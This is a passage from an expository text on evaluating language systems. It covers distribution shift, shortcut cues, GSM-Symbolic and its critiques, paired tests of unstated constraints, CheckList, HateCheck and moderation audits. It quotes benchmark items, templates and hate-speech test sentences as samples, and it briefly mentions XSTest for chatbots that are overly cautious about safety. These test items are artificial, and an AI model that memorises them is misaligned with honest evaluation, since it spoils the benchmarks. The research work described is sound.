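| Label shift | The label frequencies, $P(y)$ | The inputs found under each label, $P(x \mid y)$ | Most new pairs are neutral, while the benchmark had equal thirds |
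| Concept shift | The right label for an input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Often the inputs, $P(x)$ | New annotators don't assume that both boat sentences are about the same boat |

Each of these shifts can lower a system's accuracy without loss of ability. Suppose a system gets 95% of entailments, 95% of contradictions and 80% of neutral pairs right. Its accuracy is 90% if the labels are equally common and 83% if 80% of the pairs are neutral. Under the concept shift in the table, a system that still answers "contradiction" for the two boats is marked wrong, although it is following the old convention correctly.

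When a cue stops working, the change can be both a covariate shift and a concept shift, depending on what input a system uses. Suppose "not" becomes less common in contradictions. The right label for any complete pair of sentences stays the same, so this is only a covariate shift for a system that compares the sentences. It is a concept shift for a system that checks only for "not", because the relation between that system's input and the label has changed.

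### Two systems and one cue

When researchers randomly split a dataset, the training and test sets follow the same joint distribution. A cue therefore predicts the label about equally well in both.

In a hypothetical task with two labels and 10,000 test items, a cue agrees with the label in 95% of the items. System A follows only the cue. System B does the task with 90% accuracy, whether or not the cue is right.

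| | Correct where the cue is right (9,500 items) | Correct where the cue is wrong (500 items) | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy if the cue is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9,500 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| System B | 8,550 | 450 | 90% | 90% |

System A ranks first on the held-out test, and a larger test from the same source would only make us more confident in that ranking. The ranking reverses when the cue agrees with the label in fewer than 90% of items. The 500 items on which the cue is wrong separate the systems perfectly, but they make up only 5% of the score.

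Testing on new data exposes a shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the label in that data. MNLI's mismatched test set, for example, takes its premises from different genres, but crowd workers with the same writing habits wrote the hypotheses, so cues that come from those habits can remain.

### Equal scores, different rules

Real systems with nearly identical held-out scores can also have very different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Every run started from the same pre-trained network and used the same data, and the runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the added layer.

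All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set, and on average two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which was built to detect reliance on the word-overlap rule. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On pairs with a prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

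The earlier HANS experiment tested one BERT, which got every subject-object swap wrong. With another random start, the same experiment could have produced a network that got 66% of them right, though that is only modestly better than guessing. Networks trained from different random starts performed fairly consistently in five of the six main categories of HANS. For example, none exceeded 4% on passives.

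McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of a network's parameters fit the training data equally well, so small accidents determine which one training reaches. Later work gives this some support. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the networks that did relatively well on the overlap items and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning that a ridge of higher training error lies between the two groups' parameter settings.

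In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many systems that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in language, medical imaging and other fields. On this account, developers can't use held-out accuracy to determine which of these systems they have, even if they repeat the training and choose the run with the best score.

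### When accuracy inside and outside the distribution rises together

Some evidence also suggests that held-out accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on other data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on their original test sets and on data from different sources. On many of these shifts, classifiers with higher held-out accuracy were also more accurate on the new data, and the relation was nearly linear after both axes were rescaled. The relation was much weaker on some other shifts.

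Both findings can be true. Suppose that a system follows the cue on a share $\lambda$ of items and does the task with accuracy $a$ on the rest. With the cue from the example above, its accuracies are

$$\text{held-out} = 0.95\lambda + a(1-\lambda), \qquad \text{shifted} = 0.5\lambda + a(1-\lambda).$$

If all systems have $\lambda = 0.2$ and differ only in $a$, their shifted accuracy is 9 points below their held-out accuracy. Raising $a$ from 0.6 to 0.9 raises held-out accuracy from 67% to 91% and shifted accuracy from 58% to 82%, so the ranking is the same on both. But if all systems have $a = 0.9$ and differ only in $\lambda$, moving from no use of the cue to complete reliance on it raises held-out accuracy from 90% to 95% and lowers shifted accuracy from 90% to 50%.

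The classifiers in *Accuracy on the Line* ranged from weak to strong, so differences in general ability could explain most of the differences in their accuracy on new data. The 100 BERT models had almost the same accuracy on MNLI, so they differed mainly in the rules they had learned. HANS was also designed to reverse a cue, whereas photographs from a new source may keep most of the old cues. Held-out accuracy should therefore be fairly good for telling a weak system from a strong one, but poor for choosing between two strong systems whose scores differ by a point.

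Pre-training seems to help. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that pre-trained networks such as BERT generally lost less accuracy than older types of network when the test texts came from a different source, such as reviews of other kinds of product. Larger networks were not always more robust. Pre-training may help because it teaches a network many features of language besides the cue. But it doesn't stop fine-tuning from teaching the cue, since all 100 BERTs started from the same pre-trained network.

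Developers can also train against shortcuts. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) describes group-robust optimisation, which divides the training items into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation, and minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) first trains a deliberately biased model that uses only the cue. It then trains the main model in combination with the biased one, so that the main model gains little by learning the cue again, and discards the biased model before testing. These versions of both methods need somebody to identify the cue first. They can improve the model, but they don't change the benchmark. If such training turned system A into system B, held-out accuracy would fall from 95% to 90% even though the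 model had improved.

### What "in distribution" means for a model trained on the web

McCoy and colleagues could call MNLI's development set in-distribution and HANS out-of-distribution because they knew which data they had fine-tuned their models on. With a large language model, outsiders often can't tell whether a new test resembles something in the training data.

Even newly written test items can follow familiar patterns. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn et al., 2026) examines CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that writes yes/no questions about cause and effect. A question describes which things influence which, lists some probabilities, and might ask whether doing Y will make X more likely. In many such questions, the first two probabilities are those of X without Y and X with Y, and comparing them almost always gives the right answer. Proper causal reasoning also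 requires checking whether something else influences both X and Y.

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLADDER questions. A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, got 87% right after training on superficial features of such questions. Four open language models that had probably never trained on CLADDER scored between 52% and 64%, and all of them exceeded 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. So a model trained on old CLADDER questions may do well on new ones because it has learned superficial patterns in how the program generates them.

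This is a less certain explanation for the scores of over 90% that current reasoning models regularly get. CLADDER questions have spread across many public repositories, so the models may well have trained on some, but the rise in scores since 2023 would also fit a real improvement in reasoning. Better evidence comes from a test in which Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions, the description of what influences what, or both from the questions. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so they can't have been relying much on information that formal causal reasoning requires. Clarke and colleagues also report that models with high CLADDER scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a benchmark with similarly worded questions.

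For models like these, it seems more useful to compare the benchmark with the data people will use the model on. Users can examine both, but they can usually only guess whether data is outside the training distribution.

### Changing the names and numbers

Researchers often create a shift on purpose by altering familiar items. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. They also made harder versions with extra clauses and a version called NoOp, which adds a remark that shouldn't affect the answer. In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are slightly small. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted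 the five small kiwis.

| Model | Original 100 problems (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two extra clauses (%) | Irrelevant remark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
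| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasise that scores varied between the 50 versions and were usually lower than on the original problems. They hypothesise that the models match problems to patterns in their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* shows that chance alone could explain the variation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 independent problems, its score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$ problems. Phi-3-mini's 50 scores averaged about 80% and had a standard deviation of only 2.9. Occasional arithmetic slips would be enough to cause this much variation.

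The post also tested each model's drop individually. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results look doubtful. In the results table, the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have exactly the same scores on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 and 13 points. This may be a copying error.

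In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend a different test, which shows most of the drops to be significant but treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. They acknowledge that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a better-suited analysis. Their statistical model is equivalent to

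$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $V$ is 1 for a new problem and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ is the difficulty of template $t$. This takes into account that each original shares a template with 50 new problems. The change $\beta_1$ was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for testing so many.

The new problems also contain larger numbers than the originals. In one template, the original total is 62 toys, but the range for new totals starts at 100. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For Phi-2, one of the eight, the drop also disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic.

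Changing the numbers in GSM8K problems was a covariate shift that probably made the problems harder. If GSM8K is supposed to measure how well a model works out which operations to perform, larger numbers add what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. But correct arithmetic is part of the ability being measured if the benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can solve school math problems.

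With only 100 original problems, a real fall of three or four points could easily go undetected, so a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no drop. The ICLR Blogposts critique found weak evidence of a general decline when it pooled seven models from different families ($p$ = 0.047 or 0.078, depending on which model represented each family). Some of the smaller models of 2024 therefore probably relied on familiar versions of the problems, but GSM-Symbolic is poor evidence that language models in general can't reason. The effect of new numbers may also depend on the language. A study of nine languages, listed by the Montreal research institute Mila, found that changing the digits caused large drops in many languages with little training text.

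### Irrelevant remarks

The drops on NoOp are much larger, and the ICLR Blogposts critique confirms that they are significant for all 25 models. The dispute here is whether the remarks are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that a reader may reasonably ask why somebody would mention small fruit if it didn't matter.

Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic team worked, did not release the NoOp problems, so the post uses new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a remark for each of 945 usable problems, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each remark was irrelevant, accepting only 117. One accepted remark mentions a discount for buying 50 or more anchors in a problem about fewer than 50. A rejected one says that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change his total.

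On the unfiltered problems, the post reports almost the same drop as the original study. On the 117 accepted problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, and none of the losses was significant. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because Mirzadeh and colleagues had also tested that model, so better models can't explain why its drop disappeared.

The filter, rather than the models' ability, might explain the negligible drops. If language models tend to misread the same remarks, GPT-5.5 may have rejected just the ones that would have misled the other models. A second model used as a judge accepted 36% of the remarks, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed poorly, though the drops were negligible with either filter. People's answers to the same problems would be better evidence. If many people also subtract the small kiwis, the supposedly correct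 answers are at fault, but if hardly anyone does, the original criticism of the 2024 models stands.

### Unstated constraints

Unlike NoOp, which adds information that a model should ignore, other recent tests leave out information that a model should supply. In February 2026, social media users shared the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there.

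Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the answer "drive" is ambiguous evidence. A model may give it because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option. To distinguish these explanations, they wrote 100 pairs of scenarios. In one version of each pair, an unstated constraint applies. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer, for example by changing the object somebody has to move from a couch to a lamp. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version.

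If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the constraint is absent, its accuracy over both versions is $\frac{1}{2}(p_A + 1 - p_R)$. Accuracy on the first version alone exceeds this by

$$p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A + 1 - p_R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_R - (1 - p_A)\big).$$

So a test without the second version overstates a model's accuracy whenever the model imposes absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested did this. Some of the results were:

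| | Constraint applies: accuracy (%) | Constraint absent: accuracy (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the cautious option | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 88 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 83 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 69 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 61 | 70.5 |
| Human raters | 96 | 90 | 93.3 |

The first row is another case like system A, but here the cue is the cautious option. That option is correct in every item of the usual test and in half the items of the paired test. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the usual test and fourth on the paired test.

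However, most of the models' scores are far from those in that row, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters. The raters' score is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the items. The models also had to pick one of two options, so these results may not apply to ordinary advice, where a model can mention both.

The hardest constraints were still those that require an object to be at the destination, as at the car wash. The models chose correctly in 73% of these cases when the constraint applied, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of constraint. In a scenario about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

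In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" as the distance to the car wash grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that understood that the car had to be at the car wash should prefer "drive" about equally at every distance. Instead, each model's preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, but shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It preferred walking only weakly even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so the usual shift was enough to change its answer to "drive".

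## Behavioural testing and the case against held-out accuracy

Li and colleagues exposed a shortcut by writing items that all depend on one skill, the ability to notice an unstated constraint. Ribeiro and colleagues had already turned this way of testing into a general method, CheckList, in 2020. CheckList is based on *behavioural testing* in software engineering, where testers give a program inputs and check its outputs without examining its internal workings. Anyone can therefore use it on a commercial system whose design and training data are secret.

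Their case against relying on held-out accuracy has three premises:

- Held-out items contain the same biases as the training items, so accuracy on them may exaggerate how well a system will do in the real world.
- A single average makes it hard to find out where a system fails.
- Some skills are so basic to a task that a system which has them will pass simple cases, so a system that fails simple cases lacks the skill.

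Ribeiro and colleagues don't state the last premise in these words, but they need it to infer from failed tests that models lack "crucial skills".

The results on SNLI, MNLI and HANS support the premise about shared biases. But that premise concerns how high the scores are, and a biased test set can still rank weak and strong systems correctly, as happened with many of the image classifiers in *Accuracy on the Line*.

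If 1% of test items have a negation at the end, a system that gets all of them wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for sentences with a negation may not be enough to reveal such a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for BERT and RoBERTa networks they had fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. About 18% of the validation sentences contain a negation. BERT scored 91.5% on these and RoBERTa 93.9%, barely below their overall scores of 92.7% and 94.8%.

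A system can often label a sentence containing a negation correctly without understanding the negation. For example, "Not only moving but very funny" is praise whether or not the reader notices the "not". To learn whether a system handles negation, testers need sentences whose correct label depends on the negation.

### How CheckList works

A CheckList user fills in a table whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. They advise users to add others that matter for their task.

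There are three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers, modelled on the small checks that programmers write for each part of a program.
- An *invariance test* changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change the tweet's sentiment.
- A *directional expectation test* changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

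The tests that change an input compare a system's outputs with each other, so testers can run them on unlabelled real text. However, a system that calls every tweet neutral would pass both examples above and fail only the minimum functionality tests.

For Google's sentiment service, part of the table looked like this, with the share of cases that the service failed:

| Capability | Minimum functionality (%) | Invariance (%) | Directional expectation (%) |
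|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0 | 16.2 | 34.6 |
| Named entities | 0.0 | 20.8 | No test |
| Negation | 76.4 | No test | No test |

Writing hundreds of examples by hand takes too long, so CheckList uses templates. The negation test in the table comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The user supplies a list of words for each blank, and the program produces every combination. With two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two positive verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"), the template gives $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ sentences:

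| | Food | Flight | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| didn't + love | I didn't love the food. | I didn't love the flight. | I didn't love the service. |
| didn't + like | I didn't like the food. | I didn't like the flight. | I didn't like the service. |
| can't say I + love | I can't say I love the food. | I can't say I love the flight. | I can't say I love the service. |
| can't say I + like | I can't say I like the food. | I can't say I like the flight. | I can't say I like the service. |

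The expected answer is "negative" for all twelve cases, so the whole template needs only one label and the cases take little work to produce. CheckList also helps users build the word lists. If a user enters "I really {mask} the flight", a RoBERTa model generates words for the gap, such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", and the user sorts them into positive, negative and neutral.

### Failures on sentiment, question pairs and reading

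Ribeiro and colleagues ran their sentiment tests on Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's services in November 2019, and got similar results the following April. They also tested the BERT and RoBERTa networks. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent:

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | "That is a private aircraft." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
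| Word with a clear sentiment | "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negated neutral | "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negation far from the positive word | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

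The commercial services failed 90–100% of the cases with a negation at the end. A system that relies on the most emotional word, such as "awful", would fail in this way. BERT failed 84.8% of these cases, despite scoring 91.5% on film-review sentences with a negation.

Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that both BERT and RoBERTa fail simple negation tests is too broad for RoBERTa, which failed only 2.6% of the tests with negated negatives and 7.2% of those with the negation at the end. Its failure rates were high on sentences where other words separated the negation from what it negates, and on neutral sentences.

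They also tested both kinds of network on Quora Question Pairs, where a system has to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. BERT scored 91.1% and RoBERTa 91.3% on this benchmark, which is better than people do. Yet they failed many simple pairs:

| Question | Paired question | Right answer | BERT failed (%) | RoBERTa failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I become a person who is not biased? | ... a biased person? | Different | 18.6 | 0.0 |
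| How can I become a positive person? | ... a person who is not negative? | Same | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? | Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm? | Different | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? | Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Same | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? | Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Different | 97.4 | 100.0 |

RoBERTa failed almost every case in the last two tests. It would have passed one of them by always answering "same" or always answering "different", so it must have been reacting to some difference in the wording. In the examples, the names change places when the meaning stays the same and keep their places when it changes, so RoBERTa may have relied on the order of the names. But this doesn't explain why it also treated "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as the same question.

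For reading comprehension, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a large BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model failed every case where only the question contained a negation, such as "Who is not an actor?" after a passage about an editor and an actor. Another template produced passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is." BERT wrongly chose the man as the doctor in 89.1% of these cases, but when the names were reversed, it wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2%. A single failure rate for the template would have hidden this difference, so the objection to averages also applies to CheckList's own results.

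### Whether CheckList helps people find bugs

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, who already tested the service on public benchmarks and on their own sets of negations and emojis. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, and said that CheckList let them test even negation much more thoroughly than before.

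In a separate experiment, 18 people, split into three groups of six, tested BERT on question pairs for two hours. All had at least intermediate experience with language technology.

| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
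| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug counted as serious if the participant rated it at least 3 out of 5, meaning it was worth investigating and fixing. A new person who rated the bugs afterwards gave nearly the same results overall.

Most of the gain seems to have come from the list of capabilities to check, rather than the ability to check each one hundreds of times. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added only 0.7 serious bugs per person, a difference that could easily be chance with groups of six. The experiment measured how many failures people found, not how often users would encounter them.

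### When a failed test shows a missing skill

A failed test is strong evidence of a missing skill only if a system that had the skill would probably have passed. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{lacks skill} \mid \text{fails})}{P(\text{has skill} \mid \text{fails})} = \frac{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{lacks skill})}{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{has skill})} \times \frac{P(\text{lacks skill})}{P(\text{has skill})}.$$

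The premise about simple cases amounts to saying that $P(\text{fails} \mid \text{has skill})$ is close to zero.

BERT failed 94.6% of the tests on neutral sentences, but it had been fine-tuned on SST-2, which has only two labels, positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted its answer as neutral if it gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. Fine-tuning had trained it to be confident one way or the other, so it would probably have failed even if it could recognise a neutral sentence. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, the failure shows a mismatch between the training labels and the test.

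BERT's 84.8% failure rate on negations at the end of a sentence is good evidence that it couldn't handle this kind of negation. The mismatch doesn't explain these failures, because the test accepts either "positive" or "neutral". The training data didn't make the test impossible either, since RoBERTa learned from the same film reviews and failed only 7.2% of the cases.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose an experiment to find out whether a model fails a difficult test set because of gaps in its training data or weaknesses in the model itself. They train the model further on a few examples from the difficult set, then measure its accuracy on both the original and the difficult items.

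| Result after the extra training | What Liu and colleagues infer |
|---|---|
| The model does well on both | The original training data lacked such cases |
| Neither score changes | This type of model has a fundamental weakness |
| Accuracy on the original items falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because they contain different artifacts |

One experiment gave pre-BERT networks trained on MNLI a small amount of extra training on examples from harder test sets. One test set added the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, because networks tend to treat negation words as signs of contradiction. After training on 100 of these examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data, one network recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost and still did well on ordinary items. Extra training hardly helped with misspelled words.

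The network only had to learn to ignore one fixed phrase, though, so it had not necessarily learned how negation works. Liu and colleagues found a clearer case in a test of numerical reasoning. One hundred examples closed the whole gap, but accuracy on the original items fell. The hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the test's items, and 95% of these items were labelled "neutral". Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%.

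*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for a large RoBERTa model drawing inferences from tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its results on altered items but worsened them on the original ones. Recovery after such training is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar data partly caused the first failure, but poor evidence that the model has acquired the skill. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) raises the same worry, that a model may overfit to artifacts in the difficult test set.

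### Task demands

Developmental psychologists have long argued over what children's failures show. A child who fails a test may know the answer but misunderstand the question or forget part of it. Psychologists use the term *task demands* for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. In a 2020 paper on comparisons between people and machines, Chaz Firestone drew a related distinction between a system's competence (what it knows) and its performance (what it does). A difference in performance need not come from a difference in competence.

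Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such demands matter. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability. To test grammar, for instance, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave them. Only the first method requires the model to interpret a question.

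Models generally did better on less demanding tests, and the difference was larger for small models. This interaction with size was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies between digit patterns, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. A 7-billion-parameter model also showed its abilities earlier in training on the less demanding tests. A demanding test can therefore make a small model seem to lack an ability it has, and exaggerate the difference between small and large models.

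This is a serious problem for anyone inferring from a failed test that a model lacks a skill, but lowering a test's demands doesn't always make it more valid. Choosing between options demands less than producing an answer, but models can also exploit the options. Hu and Frank themselves distinguish a purer test from an easier one. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the items harder, while turning the sums into stories adds demands other than arithmetic.

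How much the cause of a failed test matters depends on the claim being made. Microsoft's customers will get wrong results for "but it wasn't" whether the service can't represent negation or represents it without using it. The failed test is informative to them, and to the engineers who have to fix the service, even if they don't know which is the case. But a researcher who concludes that a type of model can't represent negation has to rule out the other explanations.

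### Passed tests and artificial sentences

A system can pass a CheckList test by using a shortcut. RoBERTa labelled every question pair like "not biased" and "biased" correctly, but failed 88.6% of the pairs like "positive" and "not negative". These results are close to what it would get by answering "different" whenever only one question contained "not", which would give a perfect score on the first test and zero on the second.

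Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness. The commercial services correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, whereas BERT labelled every such sentence containing "black" or "gay" as negative. The services' success shows only that they are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

Passing has also become weaker evidence with time. CheckList's tests have been public since 2020, so newer models may have trained on them.

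Behavioural tests are proxies too. Hundreds of sentences from one template differ by only a few words, so they are closer to one observation than to hundreds. A 90% failure rate on them doesn't mean a system misreads 90% of the negations users write. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. Many people would say that becoming "a positive person" requires more than becoming "a person who is not negative".

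Templates also limit what testers can find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) says that CheckList's templates have low coverage for finding bugs, and *AutoTestForge* (2025) adds that they are complicated to design and rarely capture how several capabilities interact.

In AdaTest (2022), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg, a language model writes test cases and a person gives feedback on them. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made its users 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs and helped them fix bugs without causing new ones. With a later version, AdaTest++, users found failures in 26 topics, some of which earlier audits had underreported.

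AdaTest is better for debugging than for measurement. It searches for one model's failures, so the model's failure rate on the cases it finds partly reflects how well the search went. To compare two models, testers would need to give both the same fixed set of cases, and a set built from one model's failures would be unfair to that model.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck*, the best-developed successor to CheckList, tests systems that detect hate speech. To justify their choice of tests, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts by people who quote hateful remarks to condemn them.

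HateCheck has 3,728 cases in 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, and the other eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Röttger and colleagues made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, as in contrast sets, where a small edit reverses the right answer. They then had five people label every case and dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with all others from its template. This makes HateCheck's expected answers more trustworthy than CheckList's.

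They tested two BERT networks, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Cases | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
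| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Condemnations that quote hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

SiftNinja classified 96.2% of negated hate correctly but detected only 9.0% of the hateful cases. It labelled nearly everything harmless, so it would have got most negated hate right without processing the negation. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a system lacks a particular weakness. It does not show even that unless the system also passes the matching hateful cases.

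The first BERT correctly labelled 71.0% of the cases about disabled people and the second 37.1%, but on cases about women the first scored 34.9% and the second 52.3%. The two have the same design, so the differences between them must come largely from their training. A failure on HateCheck therefore doesn't show that BERT-type networks can't learn to do better.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

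Researchers have since adapted the method to many languages and tasks. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, and Paul Röttger and others built XSTest to find chatbots that are too cautious about safety. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), a position paper that calls for test-driven development of AI, cites CheckList, AdaTest and XSTest.

On HateCheck, large language models improved on negation but not on quotation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) prompted three models with various definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 mislabelled about 37% of the negated hateful statements, compared with 87–88% for the 2020 BERT models. But it mislabelled 94% of the condemnations that quote hate, which is worse than either BERT model. Flan-T5 mislabelled 85% of these and Mistral 77%.

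Those errors could come from an ambiguous prompt as well as from a missing skill. A text that quotes a hateful remark does contain hate speech in one sense, so a model may have judged whether hate speech was present instead of what the writer was doing. Changing the prompt to ask whether the writer endorses the remark would help to separate the two explanations.

The problem also appears outside templates. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024, using four other datasets that include many posts by real people. The services often flagged reclaimed slurs and condemnations of hate, and they missed a lot of hate expressed without slurs. On one dataset of mostly indirect hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts but wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. This audit used a different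 method from HateCheck, so their agreement on condemnations is convergent evidence.

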